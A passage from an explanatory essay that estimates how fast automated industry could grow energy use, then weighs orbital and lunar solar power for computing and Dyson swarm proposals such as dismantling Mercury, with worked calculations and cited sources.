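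American accounts show that the maximum growth rate has more than halved since 1947, because companies replaced workers with expensive equipment. That made sense when wages were high, but cheap robots could make the older methods attractive again. Binder's model used the best methods from five different years for up to 97 products comparable across decades. With the other changes except the shift towards labour, this gave a doubling time of about five months.

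Part 4 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives maximum growth rates for an economy without human workplaces. These rates imply a doubling time of about seven months with fossil fuels but 17 months with today's solar panels (author's conversions), so solar power would cancel much of the improvement. The fastest results are speculative because they combine several uncertain gains, and Binder did not recalculate how quickly the older methods would deplete minerals.

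### AI directing human workers

Growth might speed up before robots can replace people. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, describes three stages: AI first directs human workers, then robots run factories on their own, and eventually very small machines build things at the molecular scale.

The note estimates that the first stage could raise physical output about tenfold. It multiplies three gains and rounds the result down from twelve:

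| Source of gain | Increase | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Workers perform more like the best workers | 2 times | Differences in wages and in output within firms |
| Firms perform more like the best firms | 3 times | Differences in productivity between firms |
| Office workers move to manual jobs | 2 times | Judgement |

The forum version of *The Industrial Explosion* says that giving workers better instructions could raise output tenfold "within a few years". This estimate is weak because some of the best firms' advantage comes from prices, location or measurement error, which better instructions cannot reproduce. Binder cites evidence that only about a third of the productivity gap between plants comes from management, research, computing and worker education, and uses a much smaller gain. The estimate also leaves out materials and energy. Making ten times as much steel requires far more ore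 and furnace capacity, however well the workers perform, and in Binder's model even doubling energy production takes several years.

For the second stage, Forethought estimates a robot doubling time of about a year with present technology. American manufacturers produce value each year equal to about half the value of their buildings and equipment, which suggests a doubling time of two years. Forethought shortens this to about a year because factories could run day and night under better management. A separate calculation, based on how quickly a robot could earn its own cost, also gives about a year. Forethought credits Binder with suggesting the first method, so its agreement with Part 1 is not independent confirmation.

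The third stage has the least evidence. Forethought suggests that molecular-scale machines might double in days or weeks, because fruit fly populations can double in days and rats in about six weeks. As with algae, fast breeding does not show that a system could make steel or computer chips. Forethought describes its note as rough and its methods as uncertain.

### Years to each reference level

Energy use would follow these doubling times only if it grew in step with physical output, as the table assumes. The table counts time from the day full automation becomes available, whenever that is.

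| Growth path | Doubling time | 20 to 100 TW | 20 TW to 1 PW | 20 TW to 10 PW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part 3, everything reinvested | 4–8 months | 1–2 years | 2–4 | 3–6 |
| Part 1, everything reinvested | 1.2 years | 3 | 7 | 11 |
| Part 1, about half reinvested | 2.2 years | 5 | 12 | 19 |
| Part 2, 50% saving and half-year delay | 4.3 years, then 2.3 | 7 | 15 | 23 |
| All solar, half reinvested | 3.5 years | 8 | 20 | 31 |
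| Steady growth of 2% a year | 35 years | 81 | 198 | 314 |

*Author's calculations.*

The solar row is the best guide to what automation might make possible with today's technology. The slow first doubling in Part 2 would add only about a year to its timeline. Even this path requires growth of about 22% a year, five times the fastest sustained growth on record.

The estimates become less reliable as the totals rise. Part 1 allows for mining needing twice as much equipment, which may be enough for the first few doublings. Copper and waste heat would become serious limits before 10 PW, so the last column shows only what the growth rates imply.

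### What if some jobs stay human?

All these high growth rates apply only if machines can do every job in mining, manufacturing, construction and energy. Today's robots can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, but they are a long way from running a copper mine.

Binder argues that partial automation could still allow production to grow 20-fold before labour ran short, if people had to do only one task in 20 and workers freed from the other 19 could move to it. For energy, that would be enough to reach 400 TW but not 1 PW (author's calculation). The argument depends on people being able to retrain and move. A shortage of a few thousand specialists could hold up production long before workers in general became scarce.

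Human services could also become expensive compared with manufactured goods, which might keep measured economic growth low even while output of steel and electricity grew rapidly. This matters less here because energy is a physical quantity, and expensive services would not stop anyone from building power stations.

### Would anyone want so much output?

A factory can expand only if someone buys its output or has another use for it. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. If energy use rose in proportion, it would exceed 200 TW (author's calculation). Ordinary consumption could therefore justify 100 TW, but a petawatt would need another large use, such as computing, weapons or industrial expansion for its own sake.

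Binder expects competition to motivate reinvestment. If two equal countries could each grow at 80% a year, and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would have about twice the output of the second after two years. Any government that feared its rival would find that gap hard to ignore. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* discusses why authoritarian states might have an advantage in such a race.

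Competition makes deliberate restraint harder but doesn't guarantee a race. Voters may object to mines and power lines, and rival governments sometimes agree to limits. Binder replies that if one place bans the robots, construction will move to another. This is convincing for factories, which can go almost anywhere, but less so for mines, which have to be where the ore is, and for power lines that serve existing cities.

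### What national accounts can miss

Input–output tables record money spent on broad categories of goods, so they can hide a shortage of one essential machine. A reader of Part 1 suggested that advanced chip factories might be the tightest bottleneck. Binder, posting as djbinder, replied that chips account for too little of the total equipment to limit growth much, and that companies could build more chip plants to make up for long lead times. Binder acknowledged that the bottleneck might be hidden inside a larger industry.

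The American government reports equipment for only about 70 broad industries, so Binder gave each of the 398 smaller ones its broader industry's average. A chip factory therefore gets the same amount of equipment per dollar of output as a plant making simpler electronics. Binder's model also treats the United States as a closed economy that can make everything it now imports, including machines that only a few foreign companies know how to build.

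A model of this kind can show that growth is possible under its assumptions, but not that it is likely. Vasco Grilo made this point on a discussion forum when sharing *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), a podcast interview with Binder. Estimating that likelihood would also require knowing the chances of full automation, high saving and political consent, which an input–output table does not include. The results do weaken the objection that factories and machines could not reproduce quickly enough for explosive growth.

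### Why many economists expect much less

The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add about 1% to American output over ten years. Binder objects that this assumes AI will remain roughly as capable as it was in 2023. Acemoglu was forecasting the next decade, while Binder was calculating what would follow full automation, so both could be right if full automation is slow to arrive. But AI has improved so much since 2023 that Acemoglu's figure now looks too low.

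Other economists are less certain. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) ask whether AI will be more like the light bulb or like the dynamo and the microscope. The light bulb raised productivity growth while people were adopting it. Afterwards, output stayed permanently higher but grew no faster than before. The dynamo made many other inventions possible and the microscope helped scientists make discoveries, so their effects on growth lasted longer.

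In *The Great Inflection?*, a debate published in Asterisk, the economist Matt Clancy points out that earlier transformative technologies did not cause explosive growth. Clancy still accepts some chance of explosive growth, since a few Asian economies have grown by more than 10% a year. The historical comparison is useful but incomplete, because railways and computers still needed people to build and run them.

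*The Limits to Explosive Growth*, published by the Foundation for American Innovation, doubts that the most advanced economies could grow much faster than 3% a year, even though its author expects AI to speed up science. Much of the essay criticises theories in which growth comes from new ideas, but this does not affect Binder's calculation, which needs no new ideas once machines can do the work.

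An earlier report by Davidson for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) found both explosive growth and stagnation plausible. It treated 30% a year as explosive, a rate that would take energy use from 20 to 100 TW in about six years. Acemoglu's estimate amounts to about 0.1 percentage points of extra growth a year. If that lasted and energy use kept pace, the time needed to reach 100 TW would fall from 81 years to 77 (author's calculations).

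## Solar power built in orbit and from the Moon

Solar panels in orbit take up no land, and if people use the electricity in orbit, most of its waste heat never reaches the Earth. The main obstacle is weight. SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, wants to launch 1 TW of solar capacity a year. On fairly optimistic assumptions, that would mean launching about 3,500 times as much mass as the world's rockets now put into orbit each year. So far, companies have tested orbital computing only on a small scale.

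### What a panel gains in orbit

Sunlight above the atmosphere delivers 1,360 watts per square metre, nearly seven times the 200-watt average at a sunny site on the ground (author's calculation). Most of the gain comes from avoiding night, cloud and slanting light. Sunlight in space is only about 30% stronger, according to a 2024 post by Musk quoted in *Solar power, from futurist speculation to business plan* (transhumanist_atom_understander, 2026).

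Satellites lose some of this advantage to ageing panels, batteries and onboard systems. In *Orbital Data Centers*, Turyshev (2026) of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory calculated that, with these losses, a satellite would need 5,640 square metres of panels for each megawatt of computing, or one square metre for every 177 watts. A terawatt would need about 5,600 square kilometres of panels in orbit, compared with 25,000 on sunny land (author's calculations).

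Musk says that 100 GW of solar in space is worth about 800 GW on Earth, according to Punto Informatico's *SpaceX, il piano di Musk per alimentare l'AI con l'energia del Sole*. That ratio is reasonable for the world's average solar panel, which produces about 13% of its rated output over time. At a good site, 500 to 600 GWp would be enough, plus some extra to cover battery losses (author's calculations).

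Near-constant sunlight also depends on the orbit. *Revolutionizing Wireless Communications with Space Data Centers* (2026) describes orbits that stay close to the line between day and night, where satellites rarely enter the Earth's shadow. But the sample layout in SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026) puts only half of its satellites in such orbits. The other half would circle closer to the equator and could spend up to a third of each orbit in darkness (author's calculation).

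### Cooling, radiation and repair

A satellite has no air or water to carry heat away, so it must radiate nearly all the power it uses. A radiator emits heat in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature in kelvins, so running it 10% hotter removes 46% more heat. But the computer chips it cools limit how hot it can run.

Turyshev allows 2,500 square metres of radiator per megawatt of computing. SpaceX's AI1 satellite would have 110 square metres for up to 150 kW, according to *Starmind AI1* (Schock, 2026), so each square metre would have to shed more than three times as much heat as Turyshev assumes. This is possible if 110 square metres is the area of one face and both faces radiate at about 60 °C. If it is the combined area of both faces, the radiator would have to run at about 120 °C, too hot for ordinary chips (author's calculations, ignoring heat from the Sun and Earth).

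*Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes a simpler arrangement that spreads the chips across the back of the solar cells and uses the whole panel as the radiator. A flat panel facing the Sun at the Earth's distance settles at about 58 °C if both faces radiate freely, whether or not its electricity powers chips before becoming heat (author's calculation). Cooling therefore adds weight and complexity but does not rule out computing in space.

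Radiation gradually weakens solar cells and can corrupt or destroy chips. Large panels and radiators are also more likely than small ones to be hit by debris. Turyshev assumes that operators replace failed satellites instead of sending crews to repair them. Robots might do some repairs, but *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) notes that maintenance cannot reduce the radiator area or mass a satellite needs.

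### Sending the power to Earth

Space-based solar power originally meant supplying electricity to the ground. In 1968 the American engineer Peter Glaser proposed satellites that would convert sunlight into microwaves and beam them to large receiving antennas. In 2023 a California Institute of Technology experiment sent power between antennas in orbit and beamed a detectable amount to Earth, but nobody has delivered a useful supply this way. Agencies in Japan, China and Europe have studied larger systems.

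A 2024 NASA assessment estimated that electricity from two designs for solar power stations in orbit would cost 12 to 80 times as much as electricity from alternatives on the ground, though much cheaper launches and longer-lived equipment could make the costs comparable.

Power beamed to Earth still ends up as heat there, so orbital power can avoid the Earth's heat limit only if the work it powers also moves to space. Computing suits this because its product is data, which weighs nothing.

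### Plans at the end of 2026

SpaceX revealed the design of its AI1 orbital data centre satellite in June, according to Tech Times' *SpaceX AI1 Orbital Data Center Bets on Space Power and Cooling* (2026). The satellite would be 20 metres tall and 70 metres wide, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX's 230-foot-wide orbital AI data center satellite* (2026). SpaceX calls the planned constellation Starmind.

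SpaceX told the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) that a million satellites would be a "first step" towards a Type II civilisation, according to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026). The company also asked to be exempt from deployment deadlines. The FCC approved the constellation on 25 November but set deadlines, which are listed in CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation*.

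| Date | Step | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 at the earliest | First prototypes | Musk's estimate |
| 2028 at the earliest | Start of deployment | Company plan |
| November 2033 | First satellite operating | Licence deadline |
| November 2035 | 100,000 satellites | Licence deadline |
| November 2038 | 500,000 satellites | Licence deadline |
| November 2040 | One million satellites | Licence deadline |
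| No date given | 1 TW a year from Earth, then over 1 PW a year from the Moon | Musk's aim |

A million satellites of AI1's size would have a peak output of 150 GW, less than 1% of humanity's present power use. Adding 1 TW a year would take nearly seven million of them annually (author's calculations), so Musk's aim would require much larger satellites or far more licences.

Musk stated the terawatt and petawatt aims in a post on 11 November. Punto Informatico also reports that Musk said SpaceX has ordered machinery from the German firm Singulus to make 100 GW of solar cells a year. These would be heterojunction cells, which usually contain indium, the metal in shortest supply in the IEA PVPS inventory. *Там «всегда солнечно». SpaceX и Tesla собираются производить 200 ГВт солнечной энергии* (Jin, 2026) reports that SpaceX and Tesla jointly aim for 200 GW a year in space.

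One of Musk's share awards depends partly on orbital data centres delivering 100 TW of computing a year, according to *SpaceX S-1 Filing* (2026). EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX Could Be Worth 1 Million Times Annual Global Economic* reports that he has also talked of using a millionth of the Sun's energy, while calling the goals extremely difficult. Even if capacity grew by 1 PW a year, reaching that level would take 380,000 years (author's calculation).

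SpaceX warned investors in its prospectus that orbital data centres "may not achieve commercial viability", three months after Musk called them a "no-brainer", according to The Next Web's *SpaceX’s IPO filing says its orbital data centres may never work*.

Other companies are developing similar projects, including Google (Project Suncatcher) and Blue Origin (Project Sunrise). Deccan Chronicle's *US Clears SpaceX to Launch One Million Orbital Data Centre Satellites* (2026) notes that such projects have multiplied since last year. The start-up Starcloud put a satellite carrying one Nvidia H100 chip into orbit in November 2025. That chip draws at most about 700 watts, so using a terawatt would take more than a billion such chips (author's calculation).

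### How much mass would rockets have to lift?

If a complete satellite provides 100 watts per kilogram, satellites supplying 1 TW would weigh ten million tonnes. A rocket carrying 100 tonnes would have to fly 100,000 times to launch them, or about once every five minutes for a year.

Fortune (2026) reports that SpaceX has launched about 7,400 tonnes since 2023, more than 80% of the world's total in each year. If that count runs to March 2026, the world has launched at most about 2,800 tonnes a year (author's calculation).

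| Satellite design | Watts per kg | Mass of 1 TW, million tonnes | Flights of 100 tonnes | Multiple of present yearly mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turyshev's heaviest case | 17 | 59 | 590,000 | 21,000 |
| Turyshev's lightest case | 29 | 34 | 340,000 | 12,000 |
| Round figure | 100 | 10 | 100,000 | 3,500 |
| Very light satellite | 500 | 2 | 20,000 | 700 |
| Thin solar film alone | 3,400 | 0.3 | 2,900 | 100 |

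*Author's calculations. The last row uses the 100-gram film from the thin solar design at 25% efficiency, and includes no chips, radiators or structure.*

Even 100 watts per kilogram is ambitious. AI1 would carry an adapted Nvidia computer rack. The 2024 version of that rack weighs about 1.4 tonnes and draws about 120 kW, or roughly 90 watts per kilogram without panels or radiators (author's calculation). Engineers could remove much of the rack's weight, but they would have to lighten the computers as well as the power system.

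SpaceX told the FCC that its Starship rocket could lift millions of tonnes a year "when launching at rate". Its designers aim for 100 tonnes a flight with full reuse, according to the investor Tunguz. Starship was still making test flights on 14 November, according to a photograph caption in *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers* (Neenan, 2026). Going from 2,800 to ten million tonnes a year would take nearly twelve doublings, or about 24 years at one doubling every two years (author's calculation).

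Fuel would be a smaller problem. At about 1,100 tonnes of methane a flight, 100,000 flights would use roughly 4% of the world's annual natural gas production. A satellite providing 100 watts per kilogram would take about two months to generate as much energy as was in the methane burned to launch it. On Turyshev's figures, it would take seven to thirteen months (author's calculations).

The need to replace satellites limits total capacity more severely. If satellites lasted five years, launching 1 TW of capacity a year would eventually sustain 5 TW, a quarter of humanity's present power use. Sustaining 100 TW would require launching 20 TW a year, which would weigh 200 million tonnes at 100 watts per kilogram (author's calculations).

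### Can it compete on cost?

Turyshev compares the cost of a satellite with that of the buildings and power supply a data centre needs on the ground. Leaving out communications and operations, orbital computing is competitive when:

(launch cost per kg + building cost per kg) × kg per kilowatt ≤ ground cost per kilowatt

Turyshev estimates the cost of ground-based power at 10,000 to 40,000 dollars per kilowatt and the satellite's mass at about 40 kilograms per kilowatt. To match the ground cost, the satellite would have to be built and launched for 250 to 1,000 dollars per kilogram. The public price of a Falcon 9 launch alone is 3.4 to 13.5 times that amount.

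Starship is usually expected to solve the cost problem by making launches far cheaper, but lighter satellites would help just as much. At 100 watts per kilogram, the allowance for building and launching a satellite rises to between 1,000 and 4,000 dollars per kilogram (author's calculation). The upper figure would cover a Falcon 9 launch but leave little for building the satellite.

Musk also argues that ground-based solar needs huge batteries at night and other power stations in winter. This is fair for computers run entirely on solar power, but a data centre on the ground can also use the grid. Turyshev expects orbital computing to make sense first for processing data collected in space. Serving users on Earth would require long-lived, heavily used satellites and tasks that send little data back and forth.

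### Debris and re-entry

The European Space Agency counted 16,910 satellites in orbit in early 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *SpaceX Seeks FCC Approval For One Million Satellites in Space* (2026). Starmind would have about 60 times as many. Amazon Leo, Viasat and the American Astronomical Society objected to the plan, and the concerns raised included congestion, debris and environmental damage.

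SpaceX replied that the constellation would occupy only 0.005% of the volume at altitudes between 500 and 2,000 kilometres. That is a weak measure of collision risk, because objects in crossing orbits can collide at more than 10 kilometres a second, and the fragments can spread well beyond the satellites' paths.

The company's record is a better argument. The company says it operates more than 10,000 satellites and has only one inactive satellite in orbit. But most of those satellites fly low enough for air resistance to bring down a failed one within several years. In the sample Starmind layout, just over half would fly above 940 kilometres, where a dead satellite can remain for centuries. If 1% of those failed, about 5,000 would be left there (author's calculation).

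The satellites must also be removed safely. If each lasted five years, about 550 would burn up in the atmosphere every day (author's calculation). SpaceX plans to deploy them in phases and monitor the effects. It has also asked to dispose of some without re-entry, but the FCC has deferred that request.

### Building satellites on the Moon

The Moon has weaker gravity than the Earth and no atmosphere to slow a launch. Escaping the Moon takes a speed of 2.4 kilometres a second and about 2.8 megajoules per kilogram, compared with 11.2 kilometres a second and 63 megajoules per kilogram from the Earth. A mass driver would use electromagnets to accelerate cargo along a track. With an acceleration of 100 times the Earth's gravity, the track would be about 3 kilometres long (author's calculations). SpaceX's *S-1/A* (2026) says the company intends to build a mass driver.

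Lunar soil is roughly a fifth silicon by mass, and soil in the highlands is also more than a tenth aluminium. The silicon could form the solar cells, and the aluminium could form the radiators, frames and wiring.

| Step | Closest demonstration | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Mining | Astronauts and landers have brought back nearly 390 kg of samples | Any working mine |
| Refining | Blue Origin has separated silicon and metals from imitation lunar soil | Refining on the Moon |
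| Making panels | Blue Origin has made solar cells from that silicon | An automated lunar factory |
| Launching | The US Navy has fired railgun projectiles at about 2.5 km a second | Frequent launches of delicate cargo |
| Placing satellites in orbit | Ordinary spacecraft steer with engines | A propellant supply for enormous numbers of lunar payloads |

The Moon has very little carbon, nitrogen or hydrogen outside its cold polar craters, and no known rich ores of copper or silver. Factories on Earth use carbon to extract silicon from quartz, then purify it with hydrogen and chlorine compounds. A lunar factory could recycle these chemicals, but it would need an initial stock and would lose some with each cycle. Early lunar factories would also need to import chips, precision machinery and many spare parts.

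At 100 watts per kilogram, adding 1 PW of capacity a year would require launching ten billion tonnes of satellites annually, or more than 300 tonnes every second. Supplying enough silicon and aluminium would mean digging up about 30 billion tonnes of lunar soil a year, twice the mass of fossil fuels people now extract. The launcher would need at least 0.9 TW, though each satellite would take only about eight hours to generate the energy used to launch it (author's calculations).

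Imports from Earth are the harder constraint. If just 1% of the satellites' mass came from Earth, rockets would have to lift 100 million tonnes a year, ten times the launch mass for Musk's terawatt target. To keep launches to ten million tonnes a year, the lunar factories would have to make 99.9% of the mass. Raising satellite production from 1 GW to 1 PW a year would take 20 doublings, or 20 to 40 years at the one-to-two-year doubling time Binder calculated for automated industry on Earth (author's calculations). That pace assumes access to the full range of materials and machinery in a modern economy, which the Moon would not have at first.

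## Collecting the Sun's output

Plans to collect the Sun's whole output need roughly a planet's worth of material and depend on exponential growth, in which each collector helps power the construction of more. In the best-known calculation, robots take Mercury apart in 31 years. That figure does not account for the heat the robots would release, which would melt their machinery, and it depends on factories multiplying as fast as the power supply. Estimates that assume slower construction range from one to several centuries after the technology exists.

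### From a shell to a swarm

In *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation* (1960), the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested what astronomers should look for when searching for aliens. He reasoned that any aliens they found would probably have had technology for millions of years, so their industry might have grown until it used all the matter and energy around their star.

Dyson used the solar system as his example. Growth of 1% a year would multiply industry a trillionfold in about 3,000 years. Jupiter's mass, spread over a sphere at twice the Earth's distance from the Sun, would form a layer two to three metres thick, and taking Jupiter apart would use as much energy as the Sun emits in 800 years. The sphere's temperature would settle at 200 to 300 K (−73 to 27 °C), and it would radiate in the infrared. Dyson said he did "not argue that this is what will happen in our system".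 He later described the idea as "a little joke", according to Centauri Dreams' *The Dyson Sphere Search* (2022).

In a reply quoted in Wright's *Dyson Spheres* (2020), Dyson said he had meant a "loose collection or swarm of objects" on separate orbits. Some readers had taken the sphere to be a solid shell, which he said would be "mechanically impossible".

The main problems with a solid shell are strength and drift. Orbital motion cannot hold up a whole shell, so the material would have to resist the Sun's gravity. In a steel shell at the Earth's distance, the stress would be thousands of times what steel can bear, however thick the shell (author's calculation). Wright shows that the Sun's gravity and light exert no net force on a complete, uniform shell, so nothing would pull it back to the centre if a comet knocked it aside. Drift may be the easier problem, since Centauri Dreams' *Moving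 a Civilization* (2026) notes that the engineer Colin McInnes has found stable arrangements for rings and spheres.

A swarm avoids both problems because each collector follows its own orbit. It can also start small and deliver power while it grows.

### What Mercury could supply

Most later designs use Mercury instead of Jupiter. Mercury is made of rock and metal, is close to the Sun, and has weak gravity. Its mass is 3.3 × 10^23 kg. Removing all of it against its own gravity would take 1.8 × 10^30 J, which the Sun emits in about 80 minutes.

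A sphere collects the same sunlight at any distance, but a larger one needs more material and runs cooler:

| Distance from the Sun | Area of sphere | Mercury's whole mass, spread evenly | Temperature of a complete sphere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury's orbit | 4.2 × 10^22 m² | 7.8 kg per m² | 360 °C |
| Earth's orbit | 2.8 × 10^23 m² | 1.2 kg per m² | 120 °C |
| Twice the Earth's distance | 1.1 × 10^24 m² | 0.3 kg per m² | 5 °C |

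*Author's calculations, assuming that all the heat leaves from the outer surface.*

Mercury's mass spread over a sphere at the Earth's distance from the Sun would come to about 1.2 kg per square metre. The glass alone in a modern double-glass panel weighs about 10 kg per square metre, so a sphere of such panels would need more than eight times Mercury's mass. The plastic film in the thin solar design weighs 100 grams per square metre and would need less than a tenth of Mercury's mass (author's calculations), though Mercury has little of the carbon that plastic requires.

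Collectors near the Sun would probably be metal mirrors because of the temperatures they would reach. A single panel at the Earth's distance radiates from both faces and stays near 58 °C. In a complete sphere, the inner faces mostly exchange heat with one another, so heat escapes only from the outside.

Unless the swarm beams its power elsewhere, nearly all the sunlight it absorbs must leave again as heat. No design can avoid this by storing the energy. *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023) points out that a sphere that tried to store a star's output would soon hold enough energy to tear itself apart.

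### Taking Mercury apart in 31 years

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, wanted to know how easily a civilisation could send probes to other galaxies. They calculated that launching probes to every reachable galaxy would take up to six hours of the Sun's output, collected at an efficiency of one-third. To show that humanity could get that much power, they described how robots might build a swarm:

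1. Machines cover one square kilometre of Mercury with solar panels, which supply about 3 GW (author's calculation).
2. A tenth of the power runs mass drivers, which throw material off the planet. The rest goes into processing the material or is lost.
3. Factories turn half the material into collectors, mainly thin mirrors that focus sunlight on heat engines or solar cells. Each square metre of mirror weighs 3.92 kg. Processing the material and moving the collectors into orbit takes five years.
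4. The collectors beam power back to Mercury, where a third of the sunlight they intercept arrives as useful power.
5. The extra power launches more material, and the cycle repeats.

Mercury would be completely dismantled after 31 years and 85 days, with most of its mass removed in the last four years. The final batch of collectors would start operating five years later.

The scheme would grow quickly because energy is plentiful near the Sun. In less than two days, a collector would gather as much energy as was needed to launch and process its material. In one five-year cycle, each square metre of collector could power the launch of material for about 1,100 more. Even with the five-year delay, the swarm would double about every eight months (author's calculations).

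The same model shows which assumptions matter:

| Assumption changed | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| None | 33 years |
| Start with one square metre of panels instead of a square kilometre | 46 years |
| Use 1% of the power for launching instead of 10% | 52 years |
| Processing and placement take 20 years instead of five | 105 years |
| Processing and placement take 50 years | 225 years |
| Factories limit growth to one doubling every 2.2 years | 120 years |
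| Factories limit growth to one doubling every 3.5 years | 190 years |

*Author's calculations from a simplified version of the model, which gives 33 years where the original gives 31.*

The swarm's starting size hardly matters, because a swarm that doubles every eight months makes up a millionfold difference in 13 years. The collectors' efficiency matters somewhat more, and a tenfold fall in it would have the same effect as the tenfold cut in launch power. The length of the cycle has the largest effect.

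Armstrong and Sandberg call their assumptions conservative, and five years is generous for placing a collector in orbit. But they calculate only how the energy supply grows. The mines, mass drivers and factories must multiply just as quickly, and the model sets no limit on how fast machines can build them. In the final year, the mass drivers would have to launch about seven trillion tonnes a second, which is more than 400 years of fossil-fuel extraction at today's rate (author's calculation).

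They justify this with a general assumption that "any task that can be performed, can be automated". If that is true, size alone is no obstacle, but the assumption does not show how fast the machines could copy themselves. The last two rows of the table use doubling times calculated for automated industry on Earth. These are more cautious than eight months, but using them still assumes that Mercury could supply everything an industrial economy needs.

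The 31 years also begin only once the technology exists. Armstrong and Sandberg expect self-copying machines and artificial intelligence within "the next few millennia", so their calculation gives no calendar date.

### Would the machinery melt?

The pseudonymous blogger thequantummilkman, in *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, raises a more basic objection about heat. Near the end of the scheme, a large share of the Sun's power would go to one small planet. If Mercury received all of the Sun's power, its surface would have to reach about 97,000 K to radiate the heat away. Mercury's rock and metal melt at around 2,000 K, and even the most heat-resistant known material melts at about 4,000 K.

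The blogger assumes that every joule spent on lifting material releases another joule as heat. On that assumption, taking Mercury apart would take roughly 50 years with the surface at 4,000 K, 840 years at 2,000 K and 13,000 years at 1,000 K (author's calculations by the blogger's method). Ordinary machinery might survive 1,000 K with cooling.

Better mass drivers would help, but not enough to make the 31-year schedule feasible. About two-thirds of the mass would leave in the final year. Even if the heat released on the planet were only 1% of the energy used for lifting, the surface would average about 3,000 K that year. With the same losses and a surface at 1,000 K, the work would take about 130 years (author's calculations). Such low losses seem optimistic because equipment on the planet would also have to receive and convert all the beamed power.

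A better answer, which the blogger also suggests, is to make lighter collectors and leave most of Mercury unmined. Armstrong and Sandberg's allowance of 3.92 kg per square metre is half of Mercury's mass divided by the area of the sphere, and they say it is ample. Mirrors weighing 100 grams per square metre would require mining about 2.5% of the planet, assuming half the mined material is waste. Under the blogger's heat assumption, launching that much would take about 35 years at 2,000 K or 570 years at 1,000 K (author's calculations).

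Asteroids are another possible source of material. They are spread out, so they can shed heat more easily, and lifting material off them takes little energy. The whole asteroid belt has less than 1% of Mercury's mass, but if all of it were usable, it would make enough mirrors, at 100 grams per square metre, to cover more than half of a sphere at Mercury's distance from the Sun (author's calculation).

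### Smith's mirrors around Mars

Smith (2021), in *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere*, proposes a much smaller system, in which about 5.5 billion mirrors, each 20 metres across, would orbit Mars and reflect sunlight to power stations on its surface. Transmitters would beam the electricity to satellites near the Earth, which would relay it to the ground. At best, 2.77% of the sunlight reaching the mirrors would arrive as electricity, enough to supply 18.5 TW, the world's energy use in 2019.

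Smith prefers Mars to Mercury because it is cooler and easier to reach, although collecting the same power there takes 23 times the mirror area. Construction takes 47 years if 90% of the power stays on Mars to build more mirrors, 60 years if 70% does, and 83 years if 50% does.

The 47-year result depends more on launch capacity than on the energy supply. Each launcher sends up one mirror every five seconds, and builders add one launcher a year. At that rate, 5.5 billion launches would take at least 41 years even with unlimited energy (author's calculation). With only one launcher, none of the cases reaches the target within 125 years.

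Some of the engineering also needs correcting. Smith gives each mirror an average thickness of 5 cm and a mass of 89 kg, but metal that thick would weigh about 89 tonnes. A mass of 89 kg would fit a mirror 0.05 mm thick (author's calculations). The proposed orbit is only 55 km above Mars, where drag from the thin air would quickly bring the mirrors down. A higher orbit would avoid this drag, but the reflected light would spread over a much larger area of ground.

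A corrected version might work, but it would supply only as much energy as humanity uses today, about one part in 20 trillion of the Sun's output. Solar panels on 0.3% of the Earth's land could supply the same amount.

### Solar cells beyond the Earth's orbit

Peters (2025), in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, examines how a swarm of solar cells would affect the Earth. Solar cells are less efficient when hot. According to pv magazine, cells in a complete sphere at the Earth's distance from the Sun would reach about 400 K (127 °C) and could convert at most 25% of the sunlight. A larger sphere would be cooler but would need more silicon.

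Keeping the Earth habitable makes the choice of distance harder. A complete sphere inside the Earth's orbit would block all sunlight to the planet. The Earth would still receive about as much energy as before, as infrared heat from the sphere, but plants could not use it. A complete sphere outside the Earth's orbit would let sunlight reach the planet, but the sphere's inner surface would also radiate heat towards it. That would raise the Earth's temperature by 140 °C, according to Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable*.

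Peters proposes a partial swarm of solar collectors at 2.13 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, covering 22% of the sphere at that distance. It would turn 4% of the Sun's output into electricity, or 1.56 × 10^25 W, and warm the Earth by less than 3 °C. Using 10 PW of nuclear energy on the ground would warm the planet about twice as much while supplying less than a billionth of the power (author's comparison).

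The swarm would need 1.3 × 10^23 kg of silicon, equivalent to a layer about 0.2 mm thick, similar to the wafers in ordinary panels. Mercury is mostly metal and probably has less than a quarter of that much silicon (author's calculations), so builders would have to mine a larger planet or make thinner cells. Peters told pv magazine that a project of this scale is "absurd and comical" today. The study's most useful finding is that a civilisation that wants to keep the Earth habitable may have to leave much of the Sun's output uncollected, or find a way to cool the planet.

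Jiang and Das suggest using power on this scale for computing. They consider a "Matrioshka brain", a set of nested swarms in which each layer runs on the heat given off by the one inside it. They examine diamond, aluminium oxide and titanium carbide as structural materials because the inner layers would have to withstand great heat. These hot layers would also compute less per joule than the cool outer ones, because the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information rises with temperature. At about 1,020 K, the temperature Jiang and Das assume for diamond, this minimum is more than three times that at room temperature (author's calculation).

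### Keeping the collectors apart

Collectors on separate orbits can hit one another. Lacki (2025), in *Ground to Dust*, estimates how long an unguided swarm would last. If the orbits are random, the average time before a given collector has a collision is roughly:

collision time ≈ orbital period / (2π × fraction of the sphere covered)

In a complete swarm at the Earth's distance from the Sun, collectors would collide after about two months. They would hit each other at around 30 km a second, and each crash would throw out fragments that could destroy more collectors. Once started, this chain reaction could reduce the swarm to dust in a little over two days.

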